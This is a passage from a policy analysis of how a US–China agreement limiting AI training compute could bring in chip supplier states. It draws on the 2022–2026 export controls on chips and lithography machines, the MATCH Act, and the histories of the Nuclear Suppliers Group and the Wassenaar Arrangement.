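The suppliers' power over China also shrinks as AI developers learn to do more with each chip. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer who stays within MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP can, after three years, match what would have taken

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

at the start. The cap would permit a model like DeepSeek-V3 after only about one year.

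Threefold a year is the low end of the published estimates, and Peter Barnett of MIRI cites rates as high as sixtyfold in *The Closing Window*. At the sixtyfold rate, the same cap would permit the equivalent of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP after three years, far beyond any known training run. A developer could reach today's 10^26 level within the cap in just over a year, compared with a little over four years at the threefold rate. Nobody can say with confidence which rate would apply under an agreement, particularly one that restricted research as the MIRI draft does.

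The same arithmetic applies to China's factories. If export controls kept Chinese output at 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the chips China made in 2029 could do as much training as 30 million H100-equivalents can in 2026, more than Nvidia's production for this year. American developers would benefit from better algorithms too, so China would remain behind. But Chinese developers could still reach a dangerous capability a few years after American ones. Keeping China behind may satisfy those who want to preserve the American lead, such as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay.

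Barnett argues that there is no clear point after which governments will be unable to restrain AI, and gives no date for one. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett thinks that control over new chip production would be hard to regain once lost, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Training a dangerous model would be just as hard to undo, because no known method can prove that its owner has deleted every copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a remaining copy could run on a few.

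Chinese HBM production is growing, China has begun to make DUV machines, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. All three reduce what the supplier states can offer or withhold, so a plan that waits until a later stage to involve them depends on that stage coming soon. Barnett, who advises acting early under uncertainty, works for an institute that wants a halt and may be predisposed to that advice, but the case for urgency rests on these trends rather than on that preference.

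Barnett also recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept inspections. China would meet that condition only after agreeing to admit inspectors to SMIC and CXMT. So the Netherlands and Japan would have to keep restricting sales while the United States and China negotiated, and the United States would need their promise to do so before the talks began.

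## Whether Washington can bring the supplier states along: the export controls of 2022 to 2026

Washington has asked its allies for this kind of promise before. In October 2022 it restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, then spent two years getting the countries that make those products to do the same. This is the fullest example of how the supplier states respond when a great power decides first and asks them afterwards, as the bilateral-first order would require. All four cooperated to some degree, but the Netherlands took almost two years to match the American rules, and Chinese companies used that time to buy machines.

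### The American rules of October 2022

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules of 7 October 2022 treated chipmaking machines in two ways. American companies needed a licence to sell any factory in China the eleven types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips. For the many machines that can make both old and new chips, they needed a licence only if the factory made advanced chips, meaning processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better and memory of similar sophistication. SMIC's 28-nanometre plants could therefore keep buying the second kind of machine, but its 14-nanometre plants could buy neither. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case.

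The Biden administration consulted its allies but acted before they had agreed to anything. It moved quickly partly because Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could. It also wanted to show allies that it would accept the losses it was going to ask of them. It could go first because no foreign company made substitutes for the eleven types of machine.

That advantage would not have lasted. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The controls also gave Dutch and Japanese companies a new reason to help. They had avoided competing with American firms in these products because development costs were high and likely profits low, but now they could have had the Chinese market to themselves. A US–China compute limit would create a similar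 opening for any supplier that stayed out.

### From an understanding to matching rules

President Joe Biden raised the sale of DUV immersion machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month the United States reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. None of the three governments published it, and some officials told CSIS that it was more an "understanding", because some details were unsettled. People who knew its contents confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American equipment it could no longer buy. EUV machines were easy to agree on because the Dutch government had refused to license them for China since 2019.

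The secrecy was probably meant to make Chinese retaliation less likely. It also kept outsiders from learning what the two governments had promised until the regulations were published.

| Date | Step | Months after the first US rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | 0 |
| January 2023 | Unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan | Nearly 4 |
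| July 2023 | Japanese controls take effect | 9 |
| September 2023 | Dutch controls on the newest DUV immersion machines take effect | 11 |
| October 2023 | US extends its own controls to older ASML machines | 12 |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for further shipments | 15 |
| September 2024 | Dutch controls cover the older machines | 23 |
| December 2024 | US controls on machines re-exported from third countries | 26 |

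The Dutch and American rules divided ASML's machines by overlay, which measures how precisely a machine places one circuit pattern on top of the last. A smaller number means greater precision. The Dutch rules of 2023 required licences for DUV immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which covered the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Dylan recounts that Washington then claimed authority over machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. This range included the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. The Dutch government adopted the same range eleven months later, and the American rule stopped applying to those machines.

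Scher and colleagues think the next developer would need two years to catch up. A supplier that took 23 months to align, as the Netherlands did, would use up nearly all of that time. But Washington itself closed the gap in controls after 12 months by extending its own law.

### What the delay cost

In September 2023, as its new controls took effect, the Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping controlled machines to China until January 2024. According to reports that Dylan cites, ASML shipped 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. If all 37 were immersion machines, Chinese makers would need more than seven years to build as many at their current rate of about five a year.

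US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, that November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too. The Netherlands revoked licences for two of the models in January. A former American official told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". The Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML had sold. Written terms with monthly sales reports would make both problems less likely, and a compute agreement could require them from the start.

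China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, by Dylan's figures. ASML's annual reports show that the 29% covers only machine sales. With servicing included, China's share rose from about 14% to 26%, or from roughly €2.9 billion to €7.3 billion. China's share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%, and reached 70% in 2024. This growth came partly from stockpiling ahead of the controls and partly from heavily subsidized Chinese companies building factories for older chips, which the rules deliberately did not restrict.

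A similar delay would cost more in a compute agreement, because AI chips are dangerous sooner than lithography machines. If 1% of the roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents that American designers receive each month went astray during the eleven months that the first Dutch controls took, the loss would be

3.5 million × 11 × 0.01 = 385,000 H100-equivalents,

enough to break MIRI's training cap in under two hours.

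### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies to a foreign product based on how it was made and where it is going or who will use it. The product, or the main equipment in the plant that made it, must come directly from controlled American technology or software. If the rule also covers the destination or user, the seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, even if it is a Taiwanese company selling to a Chinese one.

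Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and most chip designers use American software, so the rule can cover almost any advanced chip. The October 2022 package included the rule, which extended the American controls to AI chips from TSMC.

Under a related rule, a foreign product bound for China normally falls under American law only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 Washington lowered that threshold to zero for the older DUV machines, so a single controlled part was enough. ASML could hardly avoid the rule. Its light sources come from San Diego, its machines contain chips designed with American software, and it has a large research centre in Connecticut and makes wafer inspection tools in San Jose. It also makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

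In a compute agreement, the FDPR would be most useful for blocking sales to countries that had not joined. Washington could in principle extend the rule to all of them, and TSMC or ASML would then need American permission to sell there, whatever their own governments had signed. But the rule only lets the United States forbid transactions, so Washington couldn't use it to make Taiwan admit inspectors to TSMC or South Korea limit AI training at home.

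Frequent use may also weaken the rule. Some American officials worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts, which would put those products beyond the reach of American law. Such a redesign would be slow and expensive for ASML, but each new dispute gives the company more reason to attempt it.

### Why the Dutch gave way

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's study of these negotiations, asks whether ASML gave the Netherlands real leverage over the United States. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks on research and interviews with senior former officials from both governments, and coded their answers by theme. The study does not give the number of interviewees. Dylan chose ASML as a favourable case, because if even its monopoly brings a middle power little influence, weaker monopolies should bring less.

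The interviews suggest that the Netherlands would not have controlled DUV machines when it did without American pressure. Its own China policy focused more on reducing dependence on imports, and controls were costly at home. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

The United States restricted its own companies first, which a senior Commerce official, Alan Estevez, called a "down payment", and ASML kept shipping for most of a year after the January deal. Both facts look like signs of Dutch leverage, but Dylan found that the governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that Washington would not have adopted the October rules unless it had expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking.

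American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) from the beginning, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to repair its alliances, and several later thought they should have moved faster. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if it meets three conditions:

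- It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- The leading power would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would.
- The middle power can withstand escalation, at least for a while.

ASML's machines are hard to replace, but withholding them would hurt the Netherlands at least as much as the United States, because ASML would lose sales and Washington could escalate in finance or defence. Taiwan and South Korea also make things that Americans can't easily buy elsewhere, but both rely on the United States for their security, so they would probably struggle with escalation too.

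These findings deserve some caution. Former officials may remember being less worried than they were, and nobody has much reason to mention a threat that the Dutch never made. The study also measures whether the Netherlands could change American decisions, but a supplier can damage a compute agreement with less power than that, by acting slowly or granting generous licences, as the Dutch government did in 2023.

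American restraint also depended on who was in office. An administration that cared less about its allies could get them to comply sooner, at least on exports, but they might be less willing to open their factories afterwards.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Washington dealt with South Korea and Taiwan differently because they mainly make chips, which the FDPR already covered, so it did not need them to write matching rules first. Taiwan was the quickest of the four to follow, publicly promising to support enforcement of the rule before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to anything. The promise did not guarantee compliance, as Huawei's purchases of TSMC wafers through Sophgo showed. Even with the American rule and Taiwan's support, TSMC still had to find out for itself who its customer really was.

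South Korea's position was more awkward because Samsung and SK hynix own large memory factories in China and depend on American machines to run and upgrade them. Soon after October 2022, the US Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying machines for their Chinese plants. Estevez said in February 2023 that later permissions would probably cap how advanced those plants could become.

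This arrangement gave both governments something to lose. It spared the companies immediate damage and let Washington reconsider at each renewal. It also avoided a public quarrel like the one with the Netherlands. When Washington restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, it again used American law to cover Samsung and SK hynix.

The cases of Taiwan and South Korea support the bilateral-first order for exports. Washington can extend export controls to chips within weeks of deciding to, and to chipmaking machines within about a year. Neither case involved foreign inspectors or limits on domestic computing.

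### The MATCH Act

The dispute over ASML continued after the Dutch aligned their export controls with Washington's in 2024. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, one of the two bills on allied export controls that a House committee advanced that month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original version would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and restrict sales to five named Chinese companies. It would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington expanded the FDPR.

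The committee considered a longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would give American officials 90 days to list the machines that China can't make well enough for itself and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. They would start negotiating with allies at once. If an ally had not matched the American controls after 240 days, or 300 with a waiver, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to that ally's machines. The law would cover a machine if it contained any controlled American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. Washington could lift these controls once the ally complied but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. The act would expire after five years.

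Both the committee text and the original bill also cover the servicing of machines already in China. Lithography machines need regular work by engineers who learn their skills on the job, so withholding service could reduce the output of machines that ASML delivered years ago. Servicing controls could therefore offset some of the stockpiling of 2023. If China joined a compute agreement and then broke it, the Netherlands and Japan could withhold service to slow its chip factories.

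The Dutch government, which joined Washington's Pax Silica coalition in June, has stepped up its opposition to this extension of American law. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). According to Chinese state media, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and the EU's trade commissioner has raised serious concerns (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). The Dutch parliament has also written to American lawmakers (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink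 MATCH Act*).

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of rival technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but China has begun to build DUV immersion machines, and a ban would give their makers guaranteed customers.

Beijing could also retaliate. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that Beijing would readily punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from following Washington. China imposed its 2025 rare earth controls in response to American trade measures, but they hurt European companies too.

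For months the bill looked unlikely to pass. Reiners attributes its revival to November's revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version Faisal describes gives allies 150 days again and lets ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though as of 5 December neither chamber had held its final vote.

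The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten has announced a direct appeal to Congress. Sjoerdsma says the cabinet is preparing in case the bill passes. Dutch ministers seem to be relying on argument and lobbying rather than threatening to withhold machines from American customers, as one would expect from Dylan's interviews. The Netherlands will probably comply again, with more resentment than in 2023.

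The act could also complicate a US–China agreement. If Beijing asked for chipmaking machines in return for admitting inspectors to SMIC, the act would require American officials to presume against the sales. If an ally relaxed its own controls as part of the deal, that could trigger American ones. Reiners notes that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the act, and Congress could amend it for a treaty. But American negotiators would have less to offer on their own authority.

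### When American buyers stop buying

Every control from 2022 to 2026 has restricted sales to China, and suppliers could make up the losses elsewhere. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from nearly a third in 2025. Even so, it reported record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion because of strong demand for AI chips. At that rate, a fifth of its annual sales would be about €9 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a similar figure, up to $9 billion, for the sales the act puts at risk. ASML could survive losing those sales while its other customers kept expanding.

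A joint compute limit could reduce demand from those other customers too. TSMC earned about 70% of its revenue from North American customers in 2024 and little more than a tenth from Chinese ones. Epoch AI's shares of delivered compute, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, give a similar ratio for AI chips. If future sales followed the same pattern, losing China altogether would cost chip suppliers 10% of their volume. Halving American purchases would cost them

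0.5 × 72% = 36%.

ASML sells few of its machines directly to American AI companies, but TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix buy them to meet those companies' demand.

The suppliers' actual loss would depend on what the agreement limits. A cap on training runs would still let companies buy chips to run existing models, and the MIRI draft allows sales to monitored data centres. An annual cap on chip production would cost the suppliers much more.

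The United States could make its part of the cut without the suppliers' consent by telling its own companies to buy fewer chips. But it would need help to stop TSMC from selling the spare capacity to somebody else. Suppliers with half-empty factories would want new customers far more than ASML did in 2023, when it had plenty of customers. The threat of losing American sales, one of Washington's best means of pressure, would also weaken once many of those sales had gone. Washington could still use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), because the suppliers rely on American technology.

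A joint agreement would change China's role in the suppliers' favour. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments kept their promises secret because they feared Chinese retaliation. Under an agreement, Beijing would want them to comply and could threaten retaliation against those that refused.

Washington could also accept losses first, as it did in 2022. American AI companies would lose more than anyone from a compute limit, which would make it easier to ask South Korea and Taiwan to accept losses too. But Seoul and Taipei would still have to explain the lost income at home. It would help if the United States and China committed to buying a minimum number of monitored chips each year, which would also give TSMC and SK hynix a reason to keep letting the inspectors into their factories.

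## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement show about order and membership

From 2022 to 2026 Washington negotiated chip controls with its allies one at a time. Governments have also built standing groups to coordinate exports, and two of them offer lessons for a compute agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) came after a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had jointly sponsored, so it is the nearest precedent for two rival powers agreeing first and suppliers following. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on arms and dual-use (civilian and military) goods, and its recent troubles show how much such a group depends on who its members are.

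### A treaty first, then the suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Its export rule, on which Belfield modelled the Secure Chips Agreement, covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to produce or process it, according to the NSG's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). The rule requires IAEA safeguards, which combine records of the material with inspections to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The treaty did not specify which equipment the rule covered.

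In 1971 the main exporters among the treaty's parties began meeting to settle that question, in what became the Zangger Committee. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates the committee's first list to 1974. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and stayed out of the committee. American officials worried that others would ignore the list if France sold the same goods without safeguards. The committee could list only what the treaty covered, which left out technology such as designs and know-how.

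India, which had not signed the treaty either, tested a nuclear explosive on 18 May 1974. Canada had sold it the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

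That August Kissinger decided to bring the main suppliers together, and he preferred a small, quiet meeting to a large public conference. American diplomats approached Moscow and Paris first. By December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, which meant that France had to attend, and Japan had not answered. The French government feared looking like a member of a cartel and coming under pressure to accept policies it disliked. In April 1975 Kissinger promised France that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. A few days later officials from the seven countries met in London.

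The two rival powers were therefore on the same side from the start, and the hardest negotiation was with an ally. Washington took eleven months after India's nuclear test to bring the suppliers to a first meeting. The first Dutch controls on chipmaking machines took just as long after the US controls of October 2022. One reluctant supplier also held back two others, and the Netherlands and Japan could hold each other back in the same way over DUV machines.

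The seven founding suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975 and admitted seven more countries in 1976, including the Netherlands. Britain had wanted the Dutch in sooner because they were partners in URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium. Using British archives, Stewart (2025) reports in *Finally a functional regime* that the United States agreed in principle but feared that new members would reopen the text. Admitting the Netherlands a year later made the guidelines easier to finish, and its entry required no changes to them.

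| Year | Step | Years after the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 0 |
| 1971 | The Zangger Committee begins work | 1 |
| 1974 | First Zangger list; India's test | 4 |
| 1975 | Seven suppliers meet in London | 5 |
| 1978 | The IAEA publishes the NSG guidelines | 8 |
| 1992 | The NSG adds dual-use goods and requires safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear sites | 22 |
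| 2004 | China joins the NSG | 34 |
| 2008 | The NSG makes an exception for India | 38 |

### How a trigger list works

The NSG's main list covers nuclear material, reactors, plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and the technology for all of these. Officials call it a trigger list because an order for anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The supplier's government may license the export only after the buyer's government formally promises to accept safeguards, make no explosives with the goods, and protect them from theft. For the most sensitive items, the buyer also promises not to pass them on without the supplier's consent.

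In the 1970s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) disagreed most about how far safeguards should reach. If safeguards cover only imports, a country that imports one reactor and builds another can make plutonium for weapons in the one it built. Under full-scope safeguards, a country has to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors before it can import anything on the group's control list. Canada argued for full-scope safeguards. France objected that they amounted to imposing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had refused to sign, and Kissinger would not risk losing France over the issue. The NSG adopted the full-scope rule only in 1992, after France had decided to join the treaty.

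Chip suppliers would face the same choice. As a condition of sale, they could require that inspectors monitor the AI chips they sell, or that the buyer's country declare all its AI chips, wherever they came from. Only the stricter condition would catch a country that kept its Nvidia chips in a monitored data centre and trained a forbidden model on Huawei chips elsewhere. The MIRI draft is strict in this way, requiring each member to declare every cluster above the threshold.

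The NSG's other list covers dual-use goods. Many of the buyers are ordinary manufacturers, so members do not demand full safeguards for each sale. They require a licence and judge the risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. When one member refuses a licence, it notifies the rest, and they consult it before approving a similar sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the goods by trying one supplier after another. Since 2004 the guidelines have also provided for controls on unlisted goods that the buyer may want for nuclear weapons.

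AI processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would suit a trigger list, because most of them go into AI data centres. Lithography machines, wafers and photoresist are also used to make phone and car chips, so they resemble the NSG's dual-use goods. Notices of refused licences for these goods would be useful even without inspections, because a Japanese official, for example, would learn that the Dutch had just turned down the same customer.

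Members apply the guidelines through their own laws, and each government decides on its own licences. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the NSG has no secretariat and no formal way to punish a member that breaks the rules. It can work with so little structure because the IAEA does the inspecting. The IAEA was already eighteen years old when the suppliers first met in London, whereas no international body yet inspects AI chips. Supplier states could draft a trigger list now, but they could not make sales depend on inspections until somebody had created an inspectorate. The United States and China are the most likely to create one, which is a good argument for starting with a bilateral agreement.

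### What the gaps cost

The five-year gap between the treaty and the London meetings probably did not cause India's test. India never signed the treaty, and Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, so a suppliers' group founded in 1970 could not have taken the reactor back.

Suppliers did have time to make new contracts in those years. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium for weapons, and West Germany was arranging a large nuclear sale to Brazil. Kissinger had promised France that the group's decisions would not apply to existing contracts, so Washington had to deal with each sale separately. France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale.

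A similar promise would be more dangerous for chips, because companies can order years of production in a few weeks. The stockpiling of chipmaking machines in 2023 shows how quickly buyers react to an announced control. A compute agreement could guard against this by exempting only contracts signed before a date well ahead of its announcement.

The second gap did more harm. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. France opposed further meetings because developing countries would think the suppliers were conspiring against them, though West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted the group to keep meeting. President Jimmy Carter's administration cared most about reprocessing and moved that question into an international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart that the study had put off the dispute over full-scope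 safeguards.

Pakistan meanwhile turned from plutonium to enriched uranium. In 1974 the engineer A. Q. Khan had given it URENCO's designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought mostly dual-use parts that were not on any export control list. These included inverters, which control the electricity supply to a motor. Lifts also use inverters, but centrifuges need ones that operate at a high frequency.

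Britain suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters, but its officials did not settle on an export control until October 1978, the year Pakistan had working centrifuges. One official worried about the control's effect on ordinary trade. Britain then approached five governments whose companies made suitable inverters and planned to approach six more whose companies might make them. It avoided the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Moscow would use the information to win influence in Pakistan. Only some countries adopted controls.

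Iraq exploited the same weakness even though it had signed the treaty. It bought dual-use goods and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. The discovery of its secret programme around the time of the 1991 Gulf War persuaded the suppliers to meet again, in The Hague. Within eleven months they agreed on a dual-use control list with 67 categories. Officials had known about the problem since the 1970s, so they could probably have written much of the list earlier if their governments had wanted it.

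Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards. That seems right, but it is less clear how much difference this would have made to Pakistan, which already had the designs and got centrifuges working only two years after Britain first became suspicious. Better coordination would more likely have delayed Pakistan than stopped it.

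This suggests that semiconductor supplier states should keep meeting even while they disagree about the largest question, and should watch for goods that seem too ordinary to control. Bonding machines such as Besi's may be one example.

Chip suppliers would also have much less time. The NSG's founders agreed on their guidelines eighteen months after India's test, and the IAEA published them after three years and nine months. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would grow over the same periods by factors of

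2.5^1.5 ≈ 4 and 2.5^3.75 ≈ 31.

A delay that was tolerable for reactors would let many times today's output leave the factories before the suppliers had common rules.

### Late members and the exception for India

South Korea joined the NSG in 1995 and China in 2004. Neither had helped to write the original guidelines, and both had to accept them in full. A candidate should also be able to supply listed goods, have working export laws and belong to the NPT or a similar agreement. China's entry shows that a large supplier can join decades after the founders without requiring them to rewrite their rules.

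A state can also follow the NSG's guidelines without joining, by writing to the head of the IAEA that it will act on them. The NSG does not check whether the state complies, and the letter gives the state no rights. A similar declaration would suit a chip supplier whose parliament needed time to approve full membership. The Dutch government, for example, could match an agreement's export lists at once and negotiate membership later.

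However, late members get as much say as the founders, including over who joins next. China led the opposition when India tried to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and 2017, and in 2019 it insisted that India sign the NPT first. India does belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where China has no vote. If a chip group that included China needed consensus to admit members, Beijing could keep Taiwan out.

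By then India had gained most of what it wanted from the NSG without joining. On 6 September 2008 the members allowed nuclear exports to its civilian sites, although its military sites remained closed to inspectors. In return, India separated its civilian sites from its military ones, accepted safeguards on the civilian sites and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the United States pressed for the exception and some members were reluctant. The reluctant members gave way, though any of them could have blocked it.

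India, whose 1974 test had led to the NSG's creation, could now trade with its members and keep its weapons. It had waited 34 years, which was a real penalty. But a similar exception would ruin a compute limit, because a favoured country could fill monitored data centres with imported chips and keep unmonitored clusters for its armed forces. The US and China both have partners they might want to exempt, and the 2008 decision suggests that smaller members would find it hard to refuse.

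### How Wassenaar works

The 17 members of CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced, began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new body admitted Russia and gave up two of CoCom's main features: each ally's veto over the others' exports and a target that everyone knew. Wassenaar's members decide on their own exports, and its founding document says it is not directed against any state or group of states.

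| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1949–1994 | Since 1975 | Since 1996 |
| Main target | Soviet bloc | Countries without full safeguards | None named |
| What one member can block | Another member's export | New rules and new members | New list entries and new members |
| Russia and China | Both outside | Soviet Union a founder, China since 2004 | Russia inside, China outside |
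| Supplier states inside | Netherlands, Japan | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |

Wassenaar has one list for arms and another for dual-use goods. Members decide the entries by consensus, write them into national law and report some of their sales to one another twice a year. A government can usually propose additions only once a year, and CSIS estimates that adding an entry can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable.

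States that share a control list can still make different licensing decisions. In the 1990s China started Project 909, an effort to build its own chip industry. CSIS recounts that Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive chipmaking equipment while American officials were still discussing whether to license sales by US firms. Under CoCom the United States could have vetoed such sales to a country the committee covered, but under Wassenaar it could only object.

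Three of the four supplier states have recently helped run the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan chaired its plenary in 2025, South Korea took over in January 2026, and the Netherlands leads its group of technical experts, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Their officials already know how to write control lists and negotiate technical thresholds, so a chip group would not have to train people from scratch. Taiwan, the fourth supplier state, is not a member of the arrangement.

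### Chip controls after 2022

Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the dual-use list, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains. Western governments had just cut off Russia's supply of chips for weapons, so Russia had little reason to help them extend their controls. The members have still agreed on minor changes. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some underwater lights, but their statement doesn't mention chips or chipmaking machines.

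Governments that wanted controls on newer technology adopted them separately. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden wrote national lists, which differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* reports that in January 2024 the European Commission called for a way to extend the EU's common list without waiting for international consensus. The same month, American and EU officials discussed expelling Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Russia was still a member at the end of 2025.

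On 8 September 2025 the Commission added items to the EU list, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. EU governments supported these additions, but Russia had blocked them. It was the first time since Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to a Financial Times report cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) calls the year a turning point.

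When it explained the new list, the European Commission (2025) still relied on commitments that EU governments had made as members of Wassenaar, even though the items had not reached the arrangement's official list. Experts had worked out many of the entries in Vienna, and governments then adopted the text at home. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that a growing number of states adopt controls this way. It also finds that the export control regimes are under strain but nobody has made a serious effort to dismantle them.

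The EU's step may make Dutch cooperation easier. The economist Robert Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, reports that Dutch officials had grown anxious about the Netherlands being the only EU country openly restricting sales to China, and wanted a common European policy so that Beijing could not single it out. The EU list also requires a licence for exports to any country outside the EU, unlike the American controls aimed at China. The Dutch could therefore use it against any state that stayed out of a compute agreement, although their officials would have to start refusing licences they now grant.

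But the workaround was slow. The EU's new list came more than three and a half years after the invasion, and the United States, Japan and others still have separate lists. Rogowsky concludes that coordination among the G7 countries lags behind their national controls. South Korea was due to chair a meeting of Wassenaar's members in Vienna in December 2026. Judging by Wassenaar's record since 2022, a compute agreement could use the group's experts and draft entries but should not depend on the group's votes.

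### When a rival's membership helps

The Soviet Union was a useful member of the NSG during the Cold War, while Russia has obstructed Wassenaar. Much of this difference is probably due to the rules each had to accept. The NSG's guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Moscow gave up some possible sales, but the guidelines did not limit what it could buy or build, and it had its own reasons to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Since 2022, however, a new entry on chips in Wassenaar's control list could help Western governments deny those chips to Russia.

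China would probably behave more like the Soviet Union if a chip group restricted only those outside the compute agreement. If other members also used the group's list to decide which machines China could buy, China would have a reason to block new entries. Governments that wanted to keep EUV machines from China could do so under national law and keep that restriction out of the group's list. Beijing would still object to the policy, but this would not delay rules against everybody else.

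### How far chips resemble nuclear equipment

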